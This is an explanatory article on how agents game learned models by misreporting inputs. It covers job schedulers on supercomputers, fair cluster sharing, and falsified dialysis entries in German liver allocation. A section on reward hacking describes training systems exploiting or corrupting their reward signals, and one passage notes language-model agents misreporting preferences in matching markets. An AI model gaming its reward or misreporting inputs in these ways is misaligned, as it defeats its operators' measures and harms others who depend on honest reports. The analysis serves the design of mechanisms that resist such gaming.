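# How agents game learned models by misreporting the inputs used for control and scheduling decisions

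## How a false report changes a model's decision

Many organisations use a learned model, a rule fitted to past data, to decide who goes first, who gets paid or which answer to trust. The model's inputs often come from the people, firms or programs that stand to gain from the decision. Gaming the model means choosing those inputs for their effect on the decision rather than their accuracy. Researchers call the subject strategic classification or performative prediction, though Podimata (2025) prefers the term in the survey's title, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*. The problem appears in nine otherwise dissimilar settings: run-time estimates on shared supercomputers, patient data in liver allocation, baselines in electricity demand response, state reports in feedback control, a field experiment in Kenya, a neural cluster scheduler, requests to a language-model server, the confidence that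 AI agents state, and learning systems that can corrupt their own reward.

### From true value to payoff

An agent is the person, firm, program or AI system that supplies an input and gains or loses from the decision. The operator runs the model and makes the decision. A few steps connect the agent's input to the operator's decision, and it matters who controls each one.

| Link | In a queue of computing jobs | Who controls it |
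|---|---|---|
| True value | The job needs 10 minutes | Neither party at the time of reporting, though the agent usually knows more about it |
| Report | The job's owner declares a length | The agent |
| Prediction | The model estimates the run time from the declaration | The operator, through the choice of data and model |
| Decision | The scheduler runs the job with the lowest prediction first | The operator, through the decision rule |
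| Payoff | The owner gets the result sooner or later | The operator's rule and all the agents' reports together |

An agent misreports when it chooses a report to change the decision rather than to convey the true value. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a "Jury", the operator, and a "Contestant", the agent. Jury publishes a classifier, a model that accepts or rejects. Contestant studies it and may then alter the input, but the alteration itself subtracts from Contestant's payoff. Jury does better the more often its verdicts on the altered inputs match the truth about the original ones. Because Jury commits first and Contestant responds, this is a Stackelberg game.

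Podimata points out that real agents seldom know the full rule. Hardt and colleagues still consider secrecy a weak defence, because details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions.

### Three jobs in a queue

Shortest-job-first is a standard scheduling rule that reduces the average time jobs take to finish. In *Scheduling*, a textbook chapter on operating systems, Arpaci-Dusseau gives the example of a 100-second job just ahead of two 10-second jobs. In that order, the jobs finish after 110 seconds on average. Running the shortest first lowers the average to 50 seconds. Whenever a long job is directly before a short one, swapping them lets the short job finish earlier by the length of the long one and delays the long job only by the length of the short one.

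Suppose jobs of 10, 4 and 2 minutes are waiting for one machine, and their owners declare the lengths. The owner of the 10-minute job declares 1 minute.

| Job | Finishes after (honest reports) | Finishes after (one false report) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 2 | 12 |
| 4 minutes | 6 | 16 |
| 10 minutes | 16 | 10 |
| Average | 8 | 12.7 |

The false report makes the long job finish 6 minutes earlier and the other two jobs finish 10 minutes later each. The scheduler applied its rule correctly throughout. A smaller lie would also have helped the long job's owner. Declaring 3 minutes would put the job in the middle, where it would finish after 12 minutes, and the average finishing time would be 10 minutes.

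The schedule also suffers when all three owners lie. If each declares 1 minute, the scheduler can't tell the jobs apart and can only pick at random. The average finishing time is then about 10.7 minutes, and the long job's expected finish is 13 minutes. Yet if only one owner went back to declaring the true time, that owner's job would go to the end of the queue.

### What counts as a misreport

The declared runtime of 1 minute is false, and the operator can expose this by running the job and timing it. An audit is a check of some or all reports against the truth.

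A report is harder to call false when the agent stages the behaviour being measured. Hardt and colleagues begin with a finding that children from homes with more books do better at school, so a school might consider the number of books in admissions. Parents who hear of this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. An inspector's count would confirm the number they report, but that number would no longer predict how well the child will do.

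Crafted inputs exploit errors in the model itself. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a robot that tricked the learned model scoring its work by placing itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. The camera image was genuine, and an audit would have found no forgery, so a fix has to change the model or add a second source of evidence.

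An operator that treats every change in an input as cheating will suppress some changes it should want, because some efforts to score better also change the outcome being predicted. Podimata contrasts a student who studies more, which changes that outcome, with one who moves to another school for a higher class rank, which changes only an input that used to go along with it. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) works out when an evaluator can design a rule that directs effort into improvement instead of gaming.

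### Why accuracy on honest data does not carry over

Developers usually test a model on past cases held out of training. This test is informative if future inputs arise the same way past inputs did, but using the model for decisions breaks that condition because it gives agents a reason to choose their inputs. In the job queue, if all past declarations were honest, the rule "run time equals declared time" has zero error over the whole archive but is wrong by 9 minutes on the first false declaration.

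The old data doesn't show how hard it is to change each input. Two models can be equally accurate on that data even if one relies on an input that anyone can change with no effort and the other on an input that takes years to change. Adding more honest reports to the data would not reveal this difference.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, derive a formula for this effect. Their model is linear. It multiplies each input by a coefficient β and sums the results. The statistician fits it to clean data, but agents who want a high prediction can later shift an input by an amount *a* at a cost of (c/2)a². An agent shifts the input until the marginal cost equals the marginal gain, at a = β/c. This makes the prediction too high by β²/c for that input, an excess that Hennessy and Goodhart call "Goodhart bias". With β = 2 and c = 1, the agent shifts the input by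 2 at a cost of 2, and the prediction is 4 points too high. The bias does not depend on how well the model fitted the clean data.

In this simple case, every agent inflates by the same amount, so the operator can correct the predictions by subtracting 4 from each. The agents keep manipulating even though they gain nothing from it, since anyone who stopped would look worse than they are. The correction requires the operator to know the agents' manipulation costs, and it works cleanly only if those costs are alike. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) cites earlier theory that when agents' costs differ and the operator cannot see the difference, a high value may come from a deserving agent or from one who can manipulate easily.

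Operators commonly respond by retraining on newer data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed this practice by treating the data as a distribution D(θ) that depends on the parameters θ of the model in use. They proved that repeated retraining converges if the loss function is sufficiently smooth and strongly convex and the data change only slightly when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Even when it does, the final model is only the best one for the data that result from its own use, and a different model may have a lower error on the data that would result from using that model instead. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that while retraining continues, the operator is using a model that no longer fits the data.

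The alternative is to train the model from the start to anticipate how people will change their inputs in response to it. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) proposes a way to do this with ordinary training methods. Hardt and colleagues tested their own version on 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They assigned a penalty to the spammer for changing each of 15 attributes, low for adding words and high for removing the link the spam is meant to spread. They then computed how spammers would respond to a standard classifier and to theirs. Theirs was more accurate, even with a small amount of gaming and with inaccurate penalties. Because the gaming was simulated, the experiment supports the method only to the extent that real spammers behave as computed.

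### When a misreport pays

Let G be what the agent gains from the changed decision, C the cost of producing the misreport, p the chance of detection and F the penalty. On average the misreport pays when

G > C + p × F.

If a lie gains an agent 100, costs nothing to prepare and brings a penalty of 1,000 when detected, the agent breaks even on average at a detection chance of 10%. It gains an average of 50 at 5% and loses an average of 100 at 20%. If the lie costs 30 to prepare, a detection chance just above 7% is enough to deter it. If the lie costs nothing to prepare but the operator also takes back the gain from any agent it catches, the break-even chance is about 9.1%, or 100 divided by 1,100.

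The detection chance p is the share of reports audited multiplied by the share of false reports that an audit recognises. If audits recognise only half of false reports, the operator must audit 20% of reports to reach a detection chance of 10%. For the attic of books, or an input crafted to exploit the model, p may stay close to zero however often the operator audits, and then only C, the cost of changing the input, deters the agent. Most models in Podimata's survey take this form and set the agent's utility equal to value minus that cost. In the game of Hardt and colleagues, acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so Contestant alters a rejected input exactly when gaining acceptance costs less than 2.

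An agent's incentive to misreport also depends on how close it is to the cutoff. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), agents just short of the cutoff choose manipulation over improvement. Manipulation takes less effort but may fail, while improvement is certain to work. An operator with a small audit budget might well start by auditing the agents near the cutoff.

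Another approach is to design the decision so that G is never positive. A system is strategy-proof if no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. *A New Lower Bound for Deterministic Truthful Scheduling* (2020) gives the standard example, in which owners of machines report how long a task would take them. The operator gives the task to the machine with the lowest reported time and pays its owner for the second-lowest reported time. If machine A needs 3 hours, machine B needs 5, and both owners report truthfully, A's owner is paid for 5 hours and does 3 hours of work. A's owner would get the same payment by reporting 4 hours and would lose the task by reporting 6. B's owner could win the task by reporting 2 hours, but would be paid for only 3 hours of a 5-hour task.

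Other payments work the same way. A critical payment is the lowest value an agent could have reported and still won service. A pivot charge equals the loss an agent's presence causes the other agents. When agents report probabilities, proper scoring rules pay them most on average for stating their real beliefs.

Without payments, making a scheduling method strategy-proof can greatly increase the time a task takes. *The Anarchy of Scheduling Without Money* (2016) reports that, for a single task and n machines whose owners are bound by what they declare, every strategy-proof method has a worst-case time at least (n+1)/2 times the best possible, or at least five times with nine machines.

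Software agents can also gain by misreporting. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) gave language-model agents full information about preferences and quotas in a matching market. Under the Boston mechanism, a manipulable rule that favours whoever ranks an option first, agents who misreported got partners they preferred. Under EADA, another manipulable rule, misreports often backfired. A rule that is hard to game may protect an operator for a while, but only a strategy-proof rule protects against agents of any skill.

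### Goodhart failures

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A Goodhart failure occurs when a measure stops tracking what it stood for because someone has made it a target. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms, some of which are much more relevant to misreporting than others.

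*Regressional* Goodhart occurs even when no one misreports. If a measure equals the goal plus some noise, choosing the highest values also selects for favourable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In a queue ordered by honest but inexact estimates, jobs whose owners guessed too low are overrepresented at the front. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this problem affects every inexact measure, so some error remains even when all agents are honest.

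In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a range where the old relation fails, as with a wind gauge that reads too low above its design limit. Crafted inputs often work this way, since they can be far from anything in the training data. *Causal* Goodhart comes from the operator's intervention. For example, a developer who uses a model of the wind to choose where to build windmills changes the wind by building them. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely even though every applicant tells the truth.

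In *adversarial* Goodhart, the variant that covers misreporting itself, an agent with its own goals causes the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this variant, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A scheduler that gives early service for short declarations similarly rewards agents for making short declarations, even false ones.

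The categories of Goodhart's law overlap. A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that agents can produce the effect through any of the other mechanisms. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) classifies a scored agent's response as causal Goodhart. Whether an agent or noise moved the measure matters more than the label, because audits and penalties can deter an agent but don't reduce noise. Severity is a separate distinction, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) reserves "strong" for cases in which pushing the measure up drives the goal towards its minimum.

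### Reward hacking

A system in training is usually said to be reward hacking when it scores well on its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the cases into two overlapping groups, those where the reward itself is flawed and those where the reward is reasonable but bugs and gaps in the environment let the system bypass the task.

Skalse and colleagues defined the idea precisely. A proxy reward is hackable if one way of behaving scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward than another. Suppose a household values cleaning three rooms equally but rewards its robot only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic earns 1 on the proxy and has a true value of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 and has a true value of 2. Rewarding the robot for both the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, would be unhackable. But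 Skalse and colleagues prove that if the system may use any randomised behaviour, a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does or when one of the two rewards is constant. The definition is strict because a proxy counts as hackable if a harmful improvement exists, whether or not training will find it.

Reward hacking can involve any of the four Goodhart mechanisms. It needs no intention to deceive, because a training process that keeps whatever scores well will also keep exploits. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires a system that actively manipulates the measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set this variant aside because its models were too weak for it, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models. Reward tampering, in which a system corrupts the sensor or memory that produces its reward, is the special case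 closest to a false report. The trained system is the agent, and its own reward signal is the report.

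## Run-time estimates on shared supercomputers and clusters

In the three-job queue described above, the owner of a 10-minute job could declare 1 minute without penalty. On many shared supercomputers, however, the declared time is a limit, and the scheduler kills any job still running when it expires. The scheduler also uses this limit to decide which jobs may start ahead of others in the queue, so users have a reason to declare too little time, to start sooner, and a reason to declare too much, to keep their jobs from being killed.

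### How backfilling works

A parallel job needs several processors at once and normally keeps them until it finishes. If jobs start strictly in order of arrival, processors stand idle whenever the next job needs more of them than are free. Mu'alem and Feitelson (2001), in *Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2*, put typical utilisation under this rule at 50 to 80%. Backfilling lets smaller jobs from further back run in the gaps. Its best-known form comes from EASY, a scheduler first used on an IBM supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. When the first job in the queue cannot start, EASY takes three steps:

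1. It lists the running jobs by their declared end times, finds the earliest moment at which enough processors will be free for the first job, and reserves that moment.
2. It counts the processors that will be left over once the first job has started.
3. It goes through the rest of the queue in order of arrival, looking for a job that fits on the processors now free. That job may start if its declared limit ends before the reserved moment, or if it needs only left-over processors.

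EASY repeats this whenever a job arrives or ends. A stricter version, conservative backfilling, gives every job a reservation on arrival and lets a later job move ahead only if it delays none of the earlier ones. Both calculate reservations from the declared limits.

Suppose a machine has ten processors. At noon, one job is using six of them and is declared to end at 2 pm. Job B, first in the queue, needs eight processors for three hours. EASY reserves 2 pm for B, which leaves four processors free for two hours. Job C, next in the queue, needs four processors and will take 1 hour 45 minutes, but its owner is not sure of this. Job D, behind C, needs three processors and has a declared limit of 90 minutes.

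| Limit declared for job C | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 hour 30 minutes | C starts at noon, and the scheduler kills it at 1.30 pm with 15 minutes of work left |
| 2 hours | C starts at noon and finishes at 1.45 pm |
| 3 hours | C does not fit, so D takes the gap. C starts at 5 pm, after B, and finishes at 6.45 pm |

### Why users ask for too much

A user who sets too short a limit almost always loses the run, while the only penalty for setting one too long is a possible wait.

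*FAIR-Compute* (Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues, 2026), a report on British research computing, describes the declared limit as insurance that users choose themselves. In its model, a completed job has a value V, each hour of waiting reduces the payoff by κ, and the operator may add a penalty afterwards. Suppose a job is worth 100 and its owner loses 5 for every hour of waiting. With a tight limit, the job waits one hour and has a 10% risk of being killed by the scheduler, so the expected payoff is 85. With a generous limit, it waits four hours with no risk, so the payoff is 80. The owner does better with the tight limit unless its risk exceeds 15%, in which case the generous limit is better.

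Mu'alem and Feitelson note that some programs can save their state at intervals and restart from the last save after the scheduler kills them. Users can therefore declare short limits for these programs and run them in one gap in the schedule after another. The researchers had no direct data on how often this happened, but on one Swedish machine about a quarter of the jobs that reached their limit had requested exactly four hours, the longest run allowed in the daytime.

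The declared run time also matters less on a lightly used machine. Zachariadis and colleagues replayed a real log from Anvil, a cluster at Purdue University, in which jobs used only about a quarter of the capacity. Very different scheduling rules produced nearly the same delays because few jobs were competing, so a false declaration could have gained little.

### What the job logs show

Mu'alem and Feitelson compared declared and actual run times for about 175,000 jobs on three IBM SP2 supercomputers, at the Cornell Theory Center, the San Diego Supercomputer Center and the Swedish Royal Institute of Technology. Between 4 and 13% of jobs ran for exactly the time requested, but the scheduler had killed at least 94% of those jobs at the limit, so few of them reflected accurate estimates.

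Among jobs that ran for at least 90 seconds and ended normally, every level of accuracy was about equally common, so a job with a two-hour limit was about as likely to take 20 minutes as 100. Users also favoured round numbers. *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates* (Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, 2007) reports that 90% of jobs use the same 20 estimates, which makes it harder for a scheduler to find a job that fits a particular gap.

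Mu'alem and Feitelson concluded that users care much more about keeping their jobs from being killed than about helping the scheduler. The logs are consistent with that explanation but cannot prove it, because a padded limit looks the same whether or not the user knew how long the job would run. Tsafrir and colleagues cite a study in which users were confident of their estimates and probably could not have improved them much. A three-hour limit on a two-hour job is a valid upper bound, but it becomes misleading when the scheduler also uses it as a prediction.

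Padded estimates do not always hurt performance. When Mu'alem and Feitelson doubled every user's estimate in simulation, average response times fell on all three machines. Tsafrir and colleagues later explained that doubled estimates make the scheduler reserve a later start than necessary for the first job in the queue, which lets short jobs start ahead of it. Each short job can delay the first job past the time it could otherwise have started. The average improves because short jobs finish sooner, but the first job, usually a long one that needs many processors, waits longer. Doubling perfectly accurate estimates improved the average even more, so the benefit came from favouring short jobs and did not depend on the users' errors.

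### Predicting from each user's past jobs

If users' estimates are poor, the operator can predict run times from past jobs instead. Mu'alem and Feitelson tried this on the Cornell log. They predicted each job's run time by taking the average for earlier runs of the same program by the same user on the same number of processors, then adding one and a half standard deviations. Where no such runs existed, they used data for the whole workload. They judged the approach unworkable because, even with this safety margin, the prediction was too short for 19.2% of jobs, and a backfilling scheduler would have killed them.

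Tsafrir and colleagues solved the problem by using separate numbers for the estimate's two functions. The user's declaration remains the limit at which the scheduler kills the job. For planning, the scheduler uses the average run time of the user's two most recently submitted jobs that have finished. If a job outlasts its prediction, the scheduler replaces the prediction with the user's limit and recalculates the reservations. Without this correction, the scheduler would keep treating the job's processors as about to become free, reserve the present time for the first job in the queue, and leave almost no gap for backfilling.

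They simulated the method on logs of about 409,000 jobs from four machines. They also tested a version that fills gaps by considering jobs in order of predicted run time, shortest first, but still gives the reservation to the job at the head of the queue.

| Average wait in minutes | Users' estimates | Predictions | Predictions, shortest job backfilled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, SP2 | 363 | 326 | 327 |
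| Cornell | 21 | 16 | 14 |
| Swedish Royal Institute of Technology | 114 | 96 | 95 |
| San Diego, Blue Horizon | 130 | 102 | 87 |

The accuracy of the run times used for planning also rose, from 31–47% to 60–62%, where 100% is perfect. Tsafrir and colleagues tried 8,640 settings of the predictor and found that recent jobs were a better guide than similar ones. Performance worsened steadily as they added older jobs to the average.

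### Can a user fake the history?

The new scheduler does not rely on what users declare, but users still control what they run. Tsafrir and colleagues do not discuss deliberate gaming, though the rule suggests an easy way to do it.

In a variation on the ten-processor example, job C needs six hours and its owner honestly requests a six-hour limit, but first runs two one-minute jobs. The scheduler then predicts one minute for C and starts it at noon in the two-hour gap. At 12.01 pm the scheduler corrects the prediction to six hours, but C is already running and can keep its four processors until 6 pm. Job B, which had a reservation for 2 pm, starts four hours late. C's owner used two minutes of computing for the trick, plus whatever time the two short jobs spent in the queue.

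A user could get short predictions for a whole batch of long jobs by running just two small jobs first. The predictor counts only finished jobs, so if the user submitted twenty long jobs right after the small ones finished, all twenty would get a one-minute prediction. When the scheduler backfills jobs with the shortest predictions first, the long jobs would also move ahead of jobs that really are short. The small jobs would not look suspicious, because between 23 and 33% of all jobs in the logs of Mu'alem and Feitelson ran for less than 90 seconds.

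A longer history would make the trick harder, since faking ten past jobs takes more effort than faking two, but it would also lose some of the improvement. Tsafrir and colleagues tested another variant that uses the last two jobs only if they had the same declared limit as the new one. A cheat could get around this by declaring six hours for the one-minute jobs.

Another variant offers more protection by using predictions only to decide the order in which jobs may fill a gap. A job still starts only if the user's own limit ends before the reservation. Job C, with its six-hour limit, could not take the two-hour gap whatever its owner had run before. A false history could only move a job ahead of others that also fit. Tsafrir and colleagues proposed this rule to prevent delays caused by honest mistakes rather than gaming. They report that it performed 1 to 10% better than shortest-first backfilling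 based on users' estimates, so the operator keeps part of the gain from using predictions.

All these results come from logs of machines where a user's past run times did not affect the next job's place in the queue, so nobody yet had a reason to fake run times.

### Inflated utilisation

Users have also gamed quantities that the operator measures directly. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a 2011 conference talk by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, gave two examples. In the first, a search company provided dedicated machines to users who could guarantee a certain level of utilisation, such as 80%. Some users ran busy-loops, code that keeps a processor occupied without doing useful work. In the second, a cloud provider set separate quotas for the "map" and "reduce" stages of data-processing jobs. Users who found the map quota too low ran their map work in reduce slots.

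Only the first story involves inflated utilisation, and its busy-loops would pass an inspection. In the second, users disguised one kind of work as another. The slides name neither company and give no dates or numbers of users, so they are evidence that people do this but not of how common it is.

Ghodsi and colleagues also show how a user can exploit a scheduler designed to keep as much of a cluster busy as possible. In their example, two users share 100 processors and 100 gigabytes of memory, and each task needs one processor and two gigabytes. If the first user claims to need two processors per task, the scheduler gives that user's tasks priority because they appear to use the cluster more fully.

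Under their remedy, dominant resource fairness, the scheduler finds the resource of which each user has the largest share and makes those largest shares equal. In this example, that resource is memory for both users, and each task takes 2% of the total. Claiming a second processor raises each task's processor share only to 2%, so each user still gets 25 tasks and the liar gains nothing. Ghodsi and colleagues prove that the rule is strategy-proof for the amounts that users request, but it does not cover run times. They also ran it on Amazon's cloud and simulated it on a week of Facebook's workload, but to measure performance and sharing, not resistance to lying.

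### Truthful queues without money

Grosof and Mitzenmacher (2022), in *Incentive Compatible Queues Without Money*, looked for a punishment severe enough to deter lies but mild enough that honest users need not pad their estimates. Their scheduler serves the job with the shortest declared time first. If a job runs longer than declared, the scheduler sends it behind all other classes of job with probability *b*. Under the BlindTrust policy, a job that escapes this punishment keeps its original priority. Under MeasuredTrust, it drops one priority level each time its run time passes another of the possible job lengths.

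In an example with jobs of length 1, 2 or 3, users estimate correctly 85% of the time and the server is busy 87% of the time. Under MeasuredTrust, a user who expects a job of length 3 does better to declare 1 when *b* is 0.14 or less. When *b* is 0.71 or more, a user who expects length 1 does better to declare 2, in case the estimate is wrong. Between these values, users do best to declare the length they expect.

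| Policy | Values of *b* that make honesty the best choice | Lowest average time in the system |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Declarations have no effect | 8.9 |
| MeasuredTrust | 0.15 to 0.70 | 7.0 |
| BlindTrust | 0.81 to 0.85 | 6.6 |

BlindTrust is faster in this example, but the operator must set *b* almost exactly right. Grosof and Mitzenmacher prove that the range for MeasuredTrust widens towards the full interval from 0 to 1 as users' estimates approach perfect accuracy.

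Honesty is the best choice only if everyone else is honest too, which is a weaker guarantee than strategy-proofness. The model also assumes that each user has one job, that users do not cooperate or know the state of the queue, and that everybody knows how often estimates are wrong. It further assumes a single server that can interrupt a job without losing any work. A supercomputer that runs many parallel jobs to completion does not meet either condition on the server, and a user with twenty jobs does not meet the one-job condition. Grosof and Mitzenmacher support the method with proofs and calculations for model queues, so how real users would respond remains untested.

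### Learning what users need

Another approach is to stop asking users for estimates they may be unable to give. *Online Learning Demands in Max-min Fairness* (Kandasamy, Sela and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach to the amount of a resource each user needs. It starts from max-min fairness, which meets small requests in full and divides what remains among the other users. If four users with equal rights need 10, 28, 40 and 50% of a cluster, they get 10, 28, 31 and 31%.

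This rule is strategy-proof if extra resources are worthless to a user whose need is met. Suppose the first user asks for 30% instead of 10%. All four users then receive 25%, and the first user gains nothing from the additional 15 percentage points, but the second user now receives less than it needs. Strategy-proofness removes the reward for overstating, but a user who overstates out of caution or ignorance can still harm the others.

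Kandasamy and colleagues therefore have the operator learn the needs over many rounds. In their example, teams share a cluster that answers web requests, and each team wants 95% of its requests answered on time. At the start of each round, a team reports how many requests it expects. The operator allocates resources, and the team then reports what fraction of its requests were answered on time. The operator uses this to estimate the resources needed per request, then multiplies that estimate by the number of requests the team expects in the next round.

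Users now report in every round, which gives them more chances to manipulate the outcome. The operator must also experiment with allocations before it knows what users need. Efficiency, fairness and strategy-proofness are then hard to achieve exactly, so Kandasamy and colleagues settled for versions that hold in the limit as the number of rounds grows. They proved results for several kinds of feedback and tested the method on synthetic problems and a web-serving task. The method has more evidence than the truthful queues, but it applies to repeated workloads with a measurable target, not to a single job of unknown length.

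### Checks after the run

The operator can also compare what a user requested with what the job consumed, for example by keeping a running trust score, and let the result affect the user's next request. Zachariadis and colleagues include a penalty in their model that depends on the gap between declared and actual run time and on the user's history. They recommend that British facilities compare requested and consumed resources after each run, but state that their simulations did not apply the penalty.

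Some facilities already link past use to future access. Zachariadis and colleagues report that DiRAC, a British computing service for physicists and astronomers, lets unused credits expire every quarter and reviews projects that use less than 50% or 80% of their allocation, depending on size. The researchers do not report whether these rules made requests more accurate.

*JASDA* (Konopa, Fesl and Beránek, 2025) proposes a scheduler for graphics processors divided into slices. The scheduler announces a free period on one slice, and waiting jobs offer pieces of work that would fit, each with a score for how useful the period would be to the job. The scheduler combines these scores with its own aims and picks the best set. A job could gain by exaggerating its score, and the design includes feedback and calibration in the scheduling loop. Konopa and colleagues call the work a concept paper and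 leave implementation and measurements for later.

If a trust score counts every job equally, it has the same weakness as a prediction from past jobs, because a user can earn a good record on trivial jobs and then exploit it on a large one. Weighting each job by the processor time it used would help. Two honest one-minute jobs on a single processor would then count for 2 processor-minutes, while one false declaration on a six-hour job with four processors would count for 1,440.

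Penalties for requesting too much can also encourage waste. A user whose job finishes after two hours of a three-hour limit could run a busy-loop for the last hour to make the estimate look perfect. A project at risk of falling below a usage threshold could use its remaining credits on pointless work. Operators would need to distinguish useful computing from pointless work to catch either, but those whom Zachariadis and colleagues interviewed had not settled how to define "productive use".

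## Falsified patient data in liver allocation

Donor livers go to patients largely in order of a score calculated from values that each patient's transplant centre supplies. The centre is the agent, and it has a reason to misreport those values because a higher score can bring its patient a liver sooner. The organisation that allocates the organs is the operator. It cannot reassign a liver after the transplant, whereas a delayed computing job can still run later.

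### How the MELD score ranks patients

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) is a formula fitted to data on patients' survival. Its developers wanted to predict outcomes after a shunt operation on the liver's blood vessels, as *Diuretic Response Prediction With MELD Score in Heart Failure* recounts, and it later proved useful for transplant candidates. The original formula combines three blood values:

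MELD = 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.20 × ln(INR) + 6.43

Creatinine builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and bilirubin when the liver fails. Both are measured in milligrams per decilitre. The INR rises as blood takes longer to clot. In the score, values below 1 count as 1, and creatinine above 4.0 counts as 4.0. According to the German Federal Court of Justice, BGH (2017), the risk of dying within three months is 1% at a score of 6 and 98% at the maximum of 40.

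Dialysis lowers creatinine, so a patient with failed kidneys could have a misleadingly good reading. The rule therefore sets creatinine to 4.0 for anyone who has had dialysis twice in the past week. *Revising model for end-stage liver disease from calendar-time cross-sections* gives the same coefficient, cap and dialysis rule for the version that Eurotransplant, the organ exchange for Germany and seven other countries, used until 2025.

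Suppose a patient has a creatinine of 1.2, a bilirubin of 10 and an INR of 2, which gives a score of 25. If the centre falsely records two dialysis sessions, creatinine counts as 4.0, which adds 9.57 × ln(4.0/1.2), or about 11.5 points, and raises the score to 36. To gain as much from bilirubin, the centre would have to report 21 times the true value. The false entry raises the score most when the kidneys are healthy, adding 13.3 points at a creatinine of 1.0 but only 2.8 at 3.0.

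The United States and Eurotransplant have since changed the formula and lowered the cap. The United States introduced MELD 3.0 in 2023 (*Validation of MELD 3.0 and ReMELD-Na scoring systems*). *Comparison of Postoperative MELD‐Based Scores in Predicting Mortality After Liver Transplantation* gives the MELD 3.0 formula. Eurotransplant's *reMELD-Na calculator* uses a version refitted to the exchange's patients.

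| Score | In use | Creatinine cap | Points gained by raising creatinine from 1.2 to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MELD | Eurotransplant, until March 2025 | 4.0 | 11.5 |
| MELD 3.0 | United States, since 2023 | 3.0 | 10.2 if albumin is 3.5, 8.5 if it is 2.5 |
| reMELD-Na | Eurotransplant, since 25 March 2025 | 2.5 | 6.6 if sodium is 138.6, 4.4 if it is 130 |

In the newer scores, the gain from falsifying creatinine varies because creatinine's weight depends on another blood value, albumin in MELD 3.0 and sodium in reMELD-Na.

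### The German transplant scandal

For each liver, Eurotransplant lists the suitable patients, starting with those in acute danger and those who need several organs, and ranks the rest by score. The BGH notes that Eurotransplant had to follow this order even if it knew for certain that a patient further down needed the liver more urgently. In September 2010 the mean score for standard allocations in Germany was 34, according to *Experience Since MELD Implementation*. The patient in the example would probably have waited a long time with a score of 25, but would have been a strong candidate with 36.

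In the summer of 2012, the public learned that doctors at the university hospital in Göttingen had manipulated patient data. The BGH's judgment describes six cases from 2010 and 2011 in which a transplant surgeon had the centre report two dialysis sessions that had never taken place. All six patients moved up the list and received livers. The surgeon had also listed patients with alcohol-related cirrhosis who had not completed the required six months of abstinence, which broke an eligibility rule but did not raise anyone's score.

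Routine checks do not seem to have exposed the scheme, although Germany had had an audit commission since 2001, according to *Dokumentation der Prüfung von Allokationsauffälligkeiten bis dato (abgeschlossene Fälle)* (2012) from the Bundesärztekammer, the German Medical Association. *Inspections in German Transplantation Centers*, from DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, attributes the later tightening of controls to a leak of information.

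The commission's early work shows how it could have missed the falsification. In a 2002 report, which the Bundesärztekammer (2012) later published, it asked for a documented reason whenever an organ did not go to the first patient on the computer's list. It left the question of its authority over events inside the centres for further discussion. Comparing allocations with the list cannot expose an invented dialysis session, because the list already reflects the false entry.

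After the scandal broke, auditors examined all 24 German liver programmes for 2010 and 2011. In September 2013 they reported signs of systematic and deliberate false statements at four centres, in Göttingen, Leipzig, Munich (the Rechts der Isar hospital) and Münster. *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) diagnostics* (Hunold, Berg and colleagues, 2021) reports that the violations included manipulated blood samples and false reports of dialysis. The Belgian broadcaster BRF reported that Münster rejected the accusation, and that auditors found smaller breaches at 15 centres but did not suspect deliberate falsification there.

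Junge Welt's *Organspendeskandal größer als gedacht* (2013), an early press report on Göttingen, cited the magazine *Der Spiegel* for a count of at least 60 irregular cases, 40% of those examined. The count included wrong medical indications and other rule breaches as well as manipulated data, so the 40% is not a rate of falsification.

The scandal may also have reduced the supply of organs. Donations in Germany fell by 12.8% in 2012, according to the Sächsische Landesärztekammer's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2012*, the annual report of Saxony's transplant commission. A vice-president of MHH, the medical school in Hannover, blamed the suspected manipulation for people's reluctance to donate. But the news broke only in the summer, so the full-year figure cannot show how much of the fall it caused.

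### Why the courts acquitted the surgeon

Prosecutors charged the Göttingen surgeon with attempted manslaughter in eleven cases, and with bodily harm resulting in death in three others where they considered the transplant medically unjustified. The regional court acquitted him in May 2015. Prosecutors appealed the acquittal on eight of the attempted manslaughter charges, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) upheld it in June 2017.

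Two of the eight cases concerned only the abstinence rule. The BGH held that breaking this rule could not support a conviction for attempted manslaughter, and that the rule's strict exclusion had no medical justification. Both patients would have died within days without a transplant.

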